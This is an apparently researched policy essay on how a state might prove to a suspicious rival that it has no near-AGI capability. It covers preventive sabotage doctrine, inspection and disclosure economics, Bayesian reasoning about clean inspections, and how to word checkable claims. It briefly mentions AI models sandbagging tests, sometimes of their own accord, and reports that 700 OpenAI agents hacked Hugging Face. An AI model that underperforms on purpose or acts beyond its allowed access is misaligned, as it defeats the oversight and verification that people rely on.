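# Proving to a suspicious rival that a state has no near-AGI capability

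## The threat of preventive sabotage and the claim to be far from AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as they do or better. There is no agreed exact definition. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, each use their own. Most of these definitions share four elements: the system does valuable tasks, at or above human level, over a general range of work, and with some autonomy. Superintelligence usually means an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task.

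A government that thinks a rival is about to reach AGI may sabotage the rival's program first. A rival that is far from AGI therefore has good reason to prove it. This is difficult because nothing it shows can rule out a stronger system elsewhere.

### The motive to strike first

The motive for preventive sabotage is the belief that AGI could lead to a large strategic advantage for the state that develops it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage in *Superintelligence Strategy*. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could, for example, destroy another's critical infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack, but the victim would still have a working nuclear deterrent. With a "strategic monopoly", the leader would also be safe from nuclear retaliation, so its rivals' survival would depend on its choices. This could happen if its AI found every missile submarine and mobile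 launcher or designed a missile defence that works.

The speed would come from AI doing AI research without people, which Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. In their example, one AI does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Taken at face value, that is the labour of a million researchers, but even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of progress into a year. The leader's advantage might then last for years, or indefinitely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington*, some American companies, led by Anthropic and OpenAI, are beginning to use their most sophisticated models to train the next generation, and researchers and industry experts believe the first to master this could pull so far ahead that nobody catches up.

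A rival that built such a system would endanger every other state if it kept control of the system, and everyone, including itself, if it lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two examples of similar reasoning from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Neither attack took place, so these precedents show that the temptation to attack is real but that governments can resist it.

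The claim that AGI would deliver a strategic monopoly is open to dispute. James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, thinks it would not. He argues that a disarming first strike on a competent nuclear power would be enormously complex and impossible to rehearse under real conditions, and that the defender has cheap countermeasures such as decoys, randomised movements, computers cut off from any network, and other means of delivery. His case seems strong to sceptics of AI superweapons, but it reduces the danger less than one would hope because, as Karl Mueller observes in the same volume, stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain the power to disarm it has the same motive to attack as one that expects this correctly.

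Mueller groups the ways to avert such an attack into three categories. A state can protect its program, for example by hardening or concealing the facilities. It can threaten retaliation, though this works poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Or it can reassure the rival through measures such as transparency. Proving that one is far from AGI is a form of reassurance, and it conflicts with protection because a state that hides its datacentres from attack also makes them impossible to inspect.

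### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the motive for sabotage into a doctrine, which they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They define it as a deterrence regime in which rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They also claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. It needs no treaty, because it only requires each side to recognise that the other can and would disable its project.

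Their example of an escalation ladder begins with espionage against a developer's internal communications, staff devices and buildings. The next step is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers steal the model, tamper with its training data, or quietly degrade the training so that the finished AI performs worse than expected. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes this sabotage harder to detect. The ladder then rises to open cyberattacks on datacentres or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks on the same targets, which the three authors think are probably unnecessary. The final step is broader hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI.

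They argue that the target can do little to protect itself. No current defence can stop hypersonic missiles from reaching a datacentre above ground. Burying one would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion, and spies and hackers could still get in. If this is right, a state that fears sabotage gains little from physical defences and has to change what its rival believes.

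Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a rival to know a good deal about a state's AI projects. They write that a single undisclosed flaw in Slack, the workplace chat program, or in the iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. They expect satellites to spot undeclared datacentres and any large government project in the desert. A state could also demand inspections under threat of attack, so that it need not rely on espionage alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states allowed unarmed overflights to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. More speculatively, they imagine AI inspectors that would read a developer's code on site and protect its secrets by reporting only a verdict, such as whether the facility is creating new destabilising models. Critics doubt that rivals can see so much.

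The doctrine needs this visibility because it aims to stop destabilising projects while leaving ordinary AI services alone. A state far from AGI is therefore at risk if an attacker can't tell the two apart. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone can make one state fear that another is about to take the gamble. They treat inspection mainly as something the threatening state extracts, but the threatened state could also offer it first.

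### Computing power, algorithms and data

Developers build AI systems from three inputs: computing power (or compute), algorithms and data. Compute comes from specialised chips, and a large datacentre holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Algorithms include the design of the model and the procedure used to train it. Data is the material the model learns from, such as text, computer code and images.

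In training, chips process the data and adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. A large run can occupy a datacentre for months, and it produces a file of weights. To run the model, its owner loads that file onto chips and gives the model questions or tasks. One copy needs a tiny fraction of the chips used in training, so the owner of a training cluster can run a great many copies at once. The 10,000 artificial researchers in the illustration above depend on this.

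Anyone trying to check on a rival will find it hard to tell training AI models from running them, because the same chips do both and a building that serves a chatbot to the public looks much like one that trains its successor. Once training ends, the product is a file that fits on a few disks. Training and running models have also become less distinct. Developers get better answers from the same weights by letting a model work longer on a problem, and a good part of modern training consists of running the model on practice tasks.

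Compute is the input outsiders can track most easily, because chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, citing a correlation of over 95% between the compute behind a model and its performance on standard tests. Their chart covers a roughly thousandfold range of compute, and over a range that wide, even a very high correlation leaves room for one developer to do noticeably better than another with the same chips. Much of that difference comes from better algorithms and data, which satellites cannot photograph.

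### The negative claim and the doubts it leaves

The prover is the state that says it is far from AGI. The verifier is the rival that must decide whether to believe it, or a body that judges on the rival's behalf. The prover makes a negative claim, that it has no near-threshold capability. This means it has neither an AI system so close to AGI that a rival would consider acting to stop it, nor a project about to produce one. The definition depends as much on what the rival would tolerate as on the technology. In a reciprocal arrangement, each state would be both prover and verifier. Because private companies do much of the work, a government would have to vouch for firms whose laboratories it does not run.

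Even if the prover opens its datacentres, hands over its records and lets the verifier test its best declared model, the verifier still has four reasons for doubt. First, the prover may have hidden chips in an undeclared datacentre or under another owner's name. Second, it may have unpublished algorithms that get more out of the declared chips than outsiders think possible. Third, its models may have abilities nobody has tested for, so the prover can be honest and still wrong. For example, the Los Angeles Times reports that 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and that OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Fourth, a model may deliberately underperform on the test, either because its developer arranged it or of its own accord, which researchers call sandbagging.

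Chinese diplomats already make an argument that resembles a negative claim. China publicly emphasises using AI across the economy over frontier research, and its diplomats argue on this basis that the United States is driving the most dangerous advances. The same newspaper reports that American officials have found evidence that entities linked to China are trying to steal or replicate the most advanced American models, which suggests to them that Beijing wants similar capabilities. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". Both views can be true, because a state that steals a finished model can skip the training for which it lacks the chips. A verifier might therefore accept everything the prover says about its hardware and still worry.

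### Where diplomacy stands

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in the spring of 2026 to begin talks on AI safety. Progress was slow until Xi's visit to Washington in September, when the two governments agreed on a dialogue and on a channel for reporting incidents. In its fact sheet, the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. The Chinese foreign ministry listed the same two results but called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

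Neither side has said publicly what counts as an incident or what it would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA in October that each government would first have to oblige its domestic AI firms to tell it when something goes badly wrong. The two sides would also need to settle how grave an incident must be before one informs the other, and would probably have to put technical experts on the job.

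Bessent set out the American plans for November in prepared remarks on the 10th. According to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and warned that nobody should have illusions about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

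Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Beijing's account was more general. According to the official news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. TechRadar reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A further round of the two countries' AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and neither government appears to have published a result by the end of the month.

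The prospects for something stricter look poor. The Los Angeles Times reported that top American officials doubted before the September summit that anyone could credibly enforce or verify an agreement on AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". An international inspectorate would be even harder to achieve. Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, while Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Inspection would also be technically difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely intertwined, and often so nearly identical, that inspectors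 would have to look deep into a state's economic and military secrets.

Nothing the two governments have publicly agreed so far obliges either of them to show which capabilities it lacks. The incident channel is for reporting things that have gone wrong, so a state with no advanced project and a state with a secret project that runs smoothly would both be expected to stay silent on it. An exchange of testing practices would show each side how the other tests its models, but not which models it has or how they scored. The exchange might still help later, because a verifier has to understand a test before it can trust the result. The understanding on military decisions covers how states use AI, so a state could fully comply with it while building AGI.

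## Why presence can be demonstrated and absence cannot

A state that has built a powerful AI system can prove it by running the system in front of witnesses, but a state that has not built one has nothing comparable to show. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) describe this as an asymmetric burden of proof. They point out that the established way for a state to prove it has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state without nuclear weapons has no equivalent test to prove that it has none.

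The problem is older than AI. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a nation about to acquire an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon might want to renounce it, to keep a desperate enemy from striking first. He added the condition "if there is any possible way to do so" (quoted in Harack et al.).

### Declared and undeclared activity

Absence is hard to prove because the prover may have undeclared activity, meaning work it has not reported to the verifier. Harack and colleagues consider it straightforward in principle for a prover to open its declared activity to inspection, though this may be awkward in practice. The prover can give a credible account of what one team does, but it can hardly show that no other team is doing something else. It can also show the verifier a law against dangerous AI research, and even cases in which it enforced that law, but this does not show that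 the government obeys the law in secret.

A declaration can therefore be correct without being complete. It is correct if every item is as the prover describes it, which inspectors can check one by one. It is complete if it omits nothing relevant, which inspectors cannot establish by studying the declaration itself. To show that it has no near-AGI capability, a state needs its declaration to be complete. If it declares ten AI projects and all ten turn out to be harmless, its rival will still worry about an undeclared eleventh.

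Harack and his co-authors describe three ways in which verifiers cope with being unable to prove absence, though none removes the problem. Verifiers start from declarations, which contain a limited number of concrete claims that an inspector could find to be false. They also look for omissions and inconsistencies, such as a warehouse that draws as much electricity as a datacentre. This search can deter cheating as well as detect it, since a state that leaves something off its declaration risks exposure.

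The last remedy depends on the supply of computing power being finite and known. Every chip the verifier can account for then reduces the size of the largest project the prover could be hiding. Harack and his co-authors admit that secret chip production would throw off this calculation. They add that the money and skilled people a country puts into its known chip factories are not available for secret ones, so the verifier could still roughly estimate how many chips it might be missing.

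Evidence of absence also goes out of date. A clean inspection in July doesn't rule out anything the state did in August, whereas a successful demonstration in July still proves in December that the state knows how to build the system.

### What a clean inspection is worth

How much a clean inspection should reassure a rival depends on how suspicious the rival already was and how often such inspections miss a capability that exists. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability with new evidence, combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the capability exists divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25.

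Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the capability exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the capability does not exist. A ratio above 1 raises suspicion and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is 1, the evidence changes nothing. Milgrom (1981) calls such evidence neutral in *Good News and Bad News*, an economics paper that builds on this rule.

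Suppose a verifier puts the chance of a near-threshold capability at 20% and sends in inspectors who never raise a false alarm. If the prover has no such capability, the result will be clean. If it has one, the result will be clean only if the inspectors miss it. The likelihood ratio of a clean result therefore equals the miss probability, the chance that inspectors find nothing when the capability exists.

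If the inspectors miss half the time, the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.125, a probability of 11.1%. If they miss one time in ten, the odds fall to 0.025, a probability of 2.4%. To reach a probability of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, the verifier needs a miss probability of 1/99 divided by 0.25, which is about 4%. The same calculation for a more trusting and a more suspicious rival gives the following results.

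| Suspicion before the check | After a clean result, if the check misses half the time | After a clean result, if it misses one time in ten | Miss probability needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.5% | 19% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 2.4% | 4% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 9.1% | 1% |

The prover has little control over how suspicious its rival is to begin with. An inspection that would satisfy a fairly relaxed government leaves a frightened one still thinking there is a 9% chance that the capability exists, and the frightened government is the one that might attack.

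If a state without the system could fake a convincing demonstration one time in a thousand, and a state with the system always succeeded, a successful demonstration would have a likelihood ratio of 1,000. It would raise a verifier's estimate that the state has the system from 20% to 99.6%, or from 1% to 91%. A verifier that still had doubts could set harder tasks of its own choosing, and a state that had the system would pass those too. Repeating an inspection helps much less, because inspectors who looked in the wrong place the first time will probably miss the same thing again.

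Real inspections also raise false alarms. If a check misses a real capability one time in ten and wrongly flags one innocent state in ten, a clean result lowers a rival's suspicion from 20% to 2.7%, slightly higher than it would be without false alarms. An alarm raises it from 20% to 69%. An innocent state that let inspectors in would therefore run a one in ten chance of making its position far more dangerous.

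The miss probability is the least reliable number here. Engineers can measure how often a sensor misses a test object, but a state that hides a project chooses the hiding place and probably knows the inspection plan. Cryptographers call an opponent a covert adversary if it follows the rules only to the extent that it could be caught breaking them. Against such an opponent, inspectors who find everything at the declared sites may still have a miss probability close to 100%, because the project is somewhere else.

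### Why a rival learns so little from silence

If innocent states are keen to prove their innocence, a rival might conclude that a state that offers no proof must have something to hide. Economists have worked out when this inference is sound.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold anywhere from none to 100. The seller knows the number and is not allowed to lie, but he can be vague. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said at least seven. If he says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he states the true number. Economists call this process unravelling. When there are many sellers, those with the fullest boxes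 gain the most by speaking up. Once they do, the average among the undisclosed boxes falls, which gives the sellers with the next fullest boxes a reason to speak, until only those with empty boxes stay silent.

Milgrom reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of information about his product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom acknowledges that this requires the buyer to be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests but does not pursue a more realistic model in which the buyer cannot check how many pieces of information the salesman has.

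Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information, and one who has some can pretend to have none (*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, 2019). Suppose that a firm is worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. A third of managers know that their firm is worth 100, a third know that it is worthless, and a third know nothing. Those with good news publish it. Investors cannot tell the other two groups apart, so they price every silent firm at 25, the average of 50 for firms whose managers know nothing and zero for the worthless ones. This overprices the worthless firms by 25 and underprices the others by the same amount.

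In this example, silence is still a bad sign, but it is no longer conclusive. Grossman's argument works only if every kind of seller can make some statement that sets him apart from all the others, and *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling breaks down when some kinds of seller cannot. A manager who knows nothing has no such statement to make, and neither does a state without a dangerous AI.

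The state may be in an even weaker position than the manager. In Dye's market, managers with good news disclose it, so investors learn something from the silence of the rest. A state that fears sabotage gains by looking weak, but strength is the only thing a state can demonstrate. A capable state that wants to avoid an attack never shows its system, and an incapable state has no system to show. Both stay silent with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 1. In Milgrom's terms the silence is neutral news, and a rival that began at 20% stays at 20%. A public denial adds nothing, because both states would issue it.

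This is strictly true only if capable states never reveal themselves, and some would, for prestige, for profit or to frighten an enemy. If 40% of capable states announced their systems, silence would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 and would lower a suspicion of 20% to 13%. The rival would have to judge how likely this particular state was to announce a system, and a state that feared sabotage would have good reason to keep it secret.

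A state that withholds information can later reveal that it did so. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) extends Dye's analysis to the case where investors learn bad news from another source. If a manager then produces figures showing that things are not as bad as investors feared, they can infer that he had the figures all along. A state could make the same mistake if foreign intelligence exposed a secret laboratory and the government promptly published test results showing that its models were modest. The results might calm the immediate fear, but they would also show that the government had been withholding information.

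An innocent state might try to gain credibility by making a visible sacrifice. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) gives an example in which managers in Dye's position can spend money in public. Investors value a silent firm at zero unless its manager spends as much as an average firm is worth. If he does, they accept that he knows nothing and pay the average price. Managers with bad news stop hiding it, because imitating him would cost as much as it brought in. The honest manager wins the investors' trust, but he has spent as much as he gains from it. A state would do better with a sacrifice that hurts the guilty more than the innocent. Switching off half its large datacentres for six months would be expensive for any country, but it would also stall a secret project that depended on them.

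A state that could prove it had no near-AGI capability might not bother, because a rival mostly chooses between sabotage and restraint, and may choose restraint without proof. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) discusses how disclosure can remain incomplete when the person receiving the information has only a few possible actions. Suppose that a rival would sabotage a state only if it thought the state was more than 10% likely to have the capability, and that five states in every hundred have it. If all of them stay silent, the rival's suspicion of each is 5% and it sabotages none. The 95 states without the capability have no urgent reason to open their laboratories, and their silence benefits the five that have it.

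The cost of proof can also lead a state to stay silent. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), people hold accurate observations of a changing situation, some older than others. If certification costs anything, those with fresh observations pay for it and those with sufficiently stale ones stay silent. A state whose last inspection was long ago might likewise stay silent because renewing the evidence is expensive.

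### Why an innocent state may refuse to prove its innocence

Baliga and Sjöström (2008) study a state that could easily prove it is unarmed but would rather not. Their model, in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, has a big power with advanced weapons facing a small power that starts without them but can try to acquire them. Inspections are cheap and infallible. The big power's leader may be a dove who does not want to attack, a hawk who attacks regardless, or an opportunist who attacks if he learns that the small power is unarmed. An unarmed state that admits inspectors exposes itself to the opportunist. Refusing inspections keeps him uncertain and can deter him from attacking, which historians of Saddam Hussein's Iraq have called "deterrence by doubt".

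An armed state may also refuse inspectors. The big power fears that some leaders would share their weapons with terrorists, and it might take an open display of weapons as a sign of such a leader. The model therefore has a stable outcome in which no state admits inspectors, and the big power learns nothing from a refusal. It also has one in which only armed states admit them, so a refusal reveals that a state is unarmed. Because the meaning of a refusal depends on what each side expects of the other, a government could misread one.

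Baliga and Sjöström also find that transparency can backfire. If inspections always reveal the truth, the small power does its best to arm, because weapons are then its only protection from the opportunist. Without inspections, doubt about whether it is armed may protect it enough that it doesn't need weapons. When weapons are neither very cheap nor very expensive, every kind of big-power leader can be better off without inspections. When weapons are so expensive that the small power would not seek them even under full transparency, the big power gains nothing from ambiguity, and the usual case for inspections holds.

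How much of this applies to AI depends on whom the prover fears. Unlike the unarmed state in the model, a state that worries only about preventive sabotage should want to look weak, because its rival would attack only if it seemed strong. But few states have only one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* describes a nation with one adversary that would attack if the nation were weak and another that would strike first if it were growing strong. Such a nation may choose to stay vague, depending on how hawkish the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

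A government might want Washington or Beijing to think its AI program is years behind, and a hostile neighbour to think that it is not. Unravelling does not help here, because the government wants to push beliefs in two directions. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that Grossman and Milgrom assume every sender wants to push beliefs in one particular direction.

Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real weapons programs take several steps, and that a state partway through may be vulnerable to a pre-emptive attack while one that has finished may be safe. They left this for later work, but it matters a great deal for AI. A state with a near-threshold capability is partway through, and it has the strongest motive to pass for one that has barely started.

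A state may also refuse inspection because it wants to hide its datacentres from attack. Harack and colleagues add that a state may have been bluffing about its power, and that an inspection could expose the bluff. Neither motive requires a secret AGI project, so a rival that treats every refusal as proof of one will eventually sabotage a state that has none.

### Negative claims over a bounded domain

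It is possible to prove a negative, despite the popular saying that nobody can. The philosopher Steven Hales made this point in his 2005 article "You Can Prove a Negative", and mathematicians do it all the time. For example, there is no prime number between 24 and 28, because 25 is divisible by 5, 26 by 2 and 27 by 3. This is a proof by exhaustion, which examines every possible case and finds that none fits. An inspector can use the same method to prove that a particular hall contains no AI chips.

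An exhaustive search can show that something is absent if the searchers know where the domain ends, can look into all of it, would recognise the object if they saw it, and can stop anyone from moving it while they look. A search for any team close to AGI has no obvious boundary. A search for a finished model is hardly more promising, because someone could carry its weights out of the building in a bag, and inspectors who found them might still underestimate what the model can do. Chips are better suited to such a search because they are bulky in the quantities that matter.

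Setting a boundary also makes the miss probability easier to reason about. Suppose that any secret project has a 90% chance of being inside the domain that inspectors search, and that their search is perfect. The miss probability is then 10%, so finding nothing lowers a suspicion of 20% to 2.4%. Searching more thoroughly inside the boundary cannot lower it further. To reach 1%, the two sides would have to widen the boundary until it had about a 96% chance of containing any secret project.

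A verifier can establish a negative without searching everywhere. If any project close to AGI needed at least a certain number of chips, the verifier would only need to show that the prover had fewer than that to spare. The argument depends on getting that minimum right, and a better algorithm would lower it.

Despite the general difficulty of proving absence, Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks a state could credibly demonstrate that it is not building a superintelligence. In his scheme, the state runs its computations on hardware that issues cryptographic commitments, a kind of digital seal that identifies data without revealing them. It later takes the data to a secure datacentre that both sides oversee. Software there checks the data against the seals and tests whether the computations followed the agreed rules, and the rival sees only the result. Simpler technology of this kind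 is already on the market, but Harack would not rely on it against a determined great power. He expects the stronger version to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

The scheme would prove a negative, but only for computing that passes through the special hardware. Chips outside the scheme issue no seals, so the verifier would still need some other reason to believe that there were too few of them to matter. Both governments would also have to agree beforehand on which computations the software should treat as a step towards AGI.

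## Wording the claim so that it can be checked

A rival could not check a government's claim that "we are far from AGI", because AGI has no agreed definition. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the same model and five others on real tasks at the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. If a state owned Fable 5.2, it could cite Hong as evidence that it was far from AGI, and its rival could dispute this by citing Mollick.

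In the claim "We are far from AGI", "far" is no clearer than "AGI". Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale with equal units, like degrees for temperature, so nobody can say how much better one model is than another. It is also unclear whether "we" includes the army and private companies, and "are" needs a date. The prover has to replace the sentence with statements that a specific observation could prove false. These can be about what its systems can do, what went into building them, or what its datacentres are doing now.

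### Capability, inputs and activity

A capability claim is a statement that no system can do a certain thing, such as complete a software project that would take a skilled person a month. A single system that does it disproves the claim. The evidence comes from how the declared models perform on tests and in ordinary use, though testers can miss some of a model's abilities. The two sides also have to agree on a list of tasks, a success rate and a number of attempts. A system that fails 19 times out of 20 may still be dangerous if its owner can easily recognise the one good answer.

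A state could make this claim truthfully and still be close to AGI. It might be about to finish a much better model, or its system might excel at something missing from the list. In *AI #197*, thezvi warns that AI will gain abilities nobody considered in advance. The state might also have AI that greatly speeds up research but can't do it alone. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found something like this at Anthropic in an 11-week review. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training on its own. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully denied having an autonomous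 AI researcher while its models were improving nearly twice as fast as before.

An input claim sets a limit on resources, for example that no project has used more than 10^27 FLOP to build a model. Records of a larger project would refute it. The evidence is mostly physical, such as chips, electricity and logs of how long the chips ran. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a limit on training compute as a stand-in for danger, because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to judge a project's safety directly.

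This stand-in fails when a developer gets more capability from the same compute. METR was confident that the acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a rival that watched only compute would have missed it. If the limit covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, the prover can use as much compute as it likes for later training and for running the finished model. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover these stages too. A developer could also start from somebody else's model and report only the compute it added, unless the limit counts all the compute that went into the original.

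An activity claim says that something is not happening now, for example that no training run above a stated size is under way. Inspectors could refute it by finding such a run, which they would look for through site visits and records of what the chips are doing. The prover could evade a size limit by splitting the run across datacentres, since twenty datacentres with 5,000 chips each have 100,000 in total. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites, because developers are getting better at training across several sites at once.

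Harack and colleagues would check a sample of small jobs to catch a run that has been split up. Suppose a state hides a run in 1,000 pieces among 100,000 jobs, and an inspector examines 500 jobs at random. The chance that none of them belongs to the run is about 0.99^500, or 0.7%. But the inspector also has to recognise a piece of the run, and Harack and colleagues say it is very difficult to tell reliably what chips are doing even when nobody is hiding anything.

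An activity claim can be true the day after a secret run ends or the day before one begins, so the prover should make all three claims together. A state that had just finished a secret run would then have to lie about its inputs or its capabilities, and probably both.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed log-perplexity as a measure that falls between inputs and capability. It shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower score is better. A state could claim that none of its pretrained models scores below a certain number, and a computer could check this for each declared model without anyone judging the model's work. The scores are comparable only if both sides use the same text and divide it into the same units. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, says Microsoft did this with OpenAI's test set and reported 0.819 for its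 MAI-2 Base, about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Log-perplexity does not capture what a model learns after pretraining, which can be a great deal. GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which OpenAI released almost three years earlier, but is far more capable.

### Which organisations and systems to include

The claim has to name the organisations it covers. These have to include military and intelligence agencies, which are the most likely places for a secret project but also the organisations the state least wants inspectors to see. Harack and his co-authors assume that agreements may have to cover these agencies, and look for checks that would not expose their secrets. The claim also has to cover private laboratories, since they build most of the leading models.

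A claim limited to the state's own territory would miss chips that its companies rent abroad. Trade records are not enough to fill this gap. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. In an earlier issue, Stewart (2026) reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. The prover should therefore declare every chip that its organisations own, wherever it is, and every chip that they use, whoever owns it. If the countries that host rented chips also declared their foreign customers, the verifier could compare those declarations with the prover's.

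The claim should deny that the state possesses a powerful model. A state that says only that it has not "developed" one may have stolen one, trained a cheap imitation on a better model's answers, or downloaded an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to use. Bogaart and her co-authors report that one open-weight model, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A country with no AI laboratory could have that ability.

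The claim should also cover systems of models, because a group of models can do more than any one of them. Suppose a program divides a month's work into hundreds of short tasks, gives them to copies of a model and has other copies check the results. The state could truthfully say that none of its models can do a month-long task, even though the system can. The wording should include any combination of models and tools, running for any length of time.

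### Why a state may be unable to vouch for its companies

A government may not know what AI systems its companies have. Forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. METR closely examined Anthropic's, but the published version of its review omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. OpenAI argues in *Research acceleration* that laboratories should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development. Until the law requires such reports, a government depends on what companies choose to tell it.

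Companies may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to AGI. In his article on perplexity, thezvi suggests that American securities law might stop Anthropic from publishing a comparable figure before 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after its IPO ends. Companies that are raising money have an incentive to exaggerate, because they want investors to think they are close to AGI, even while their government is telling a rival that they are not.

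A claim about procedure is more useful than a claim that the government knows of no such system in private hands. To refute the claim about knowledge, the rival would have to prove what officials knew, and officials could keep it true by not asking. The state could instead say that its law requires every company with more than a certain number of chips to report its largest training runs and best test results, and that auditors check the reports. The rival could refute this by finding a large company that had never reported. The verifier would still have to consider whether the companies had lied to their own government.

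### The date and the expiry

A true claim can become false the day after the state makes it, so it needs a date. How long the claim should remain valid depends on how quickly the state could develop near-AGI capability. Nuclear inspectors use a similar idea called breakout time, which is roughly how long a state would need to make a weapon. Harack and his co-authors note that breakout time affects how often inspections have to take place.

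For AI, METR publishes the best-known estimate of speed. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The time horizon is how long a human expert needs for a task that the model completes half the time. They put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR lists a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

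Suppose the prover's best system has a time horizon of 5 hours, and the prover denies having one that can handle month-long tasks, or about 167 working hours. The second figure is 33.4 times the first, so the horizon would have to double about five times. That would take about 20 months if it doubled every four months, the rate shown in the chart that METR replaced in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It would take about 15 months at the 89-day doubling time that METR (2026) estimated for the period since 2024, and about 21 months at the 129 days that Metavert gives, as of October 2026, as METR's fit for the period since 2023.

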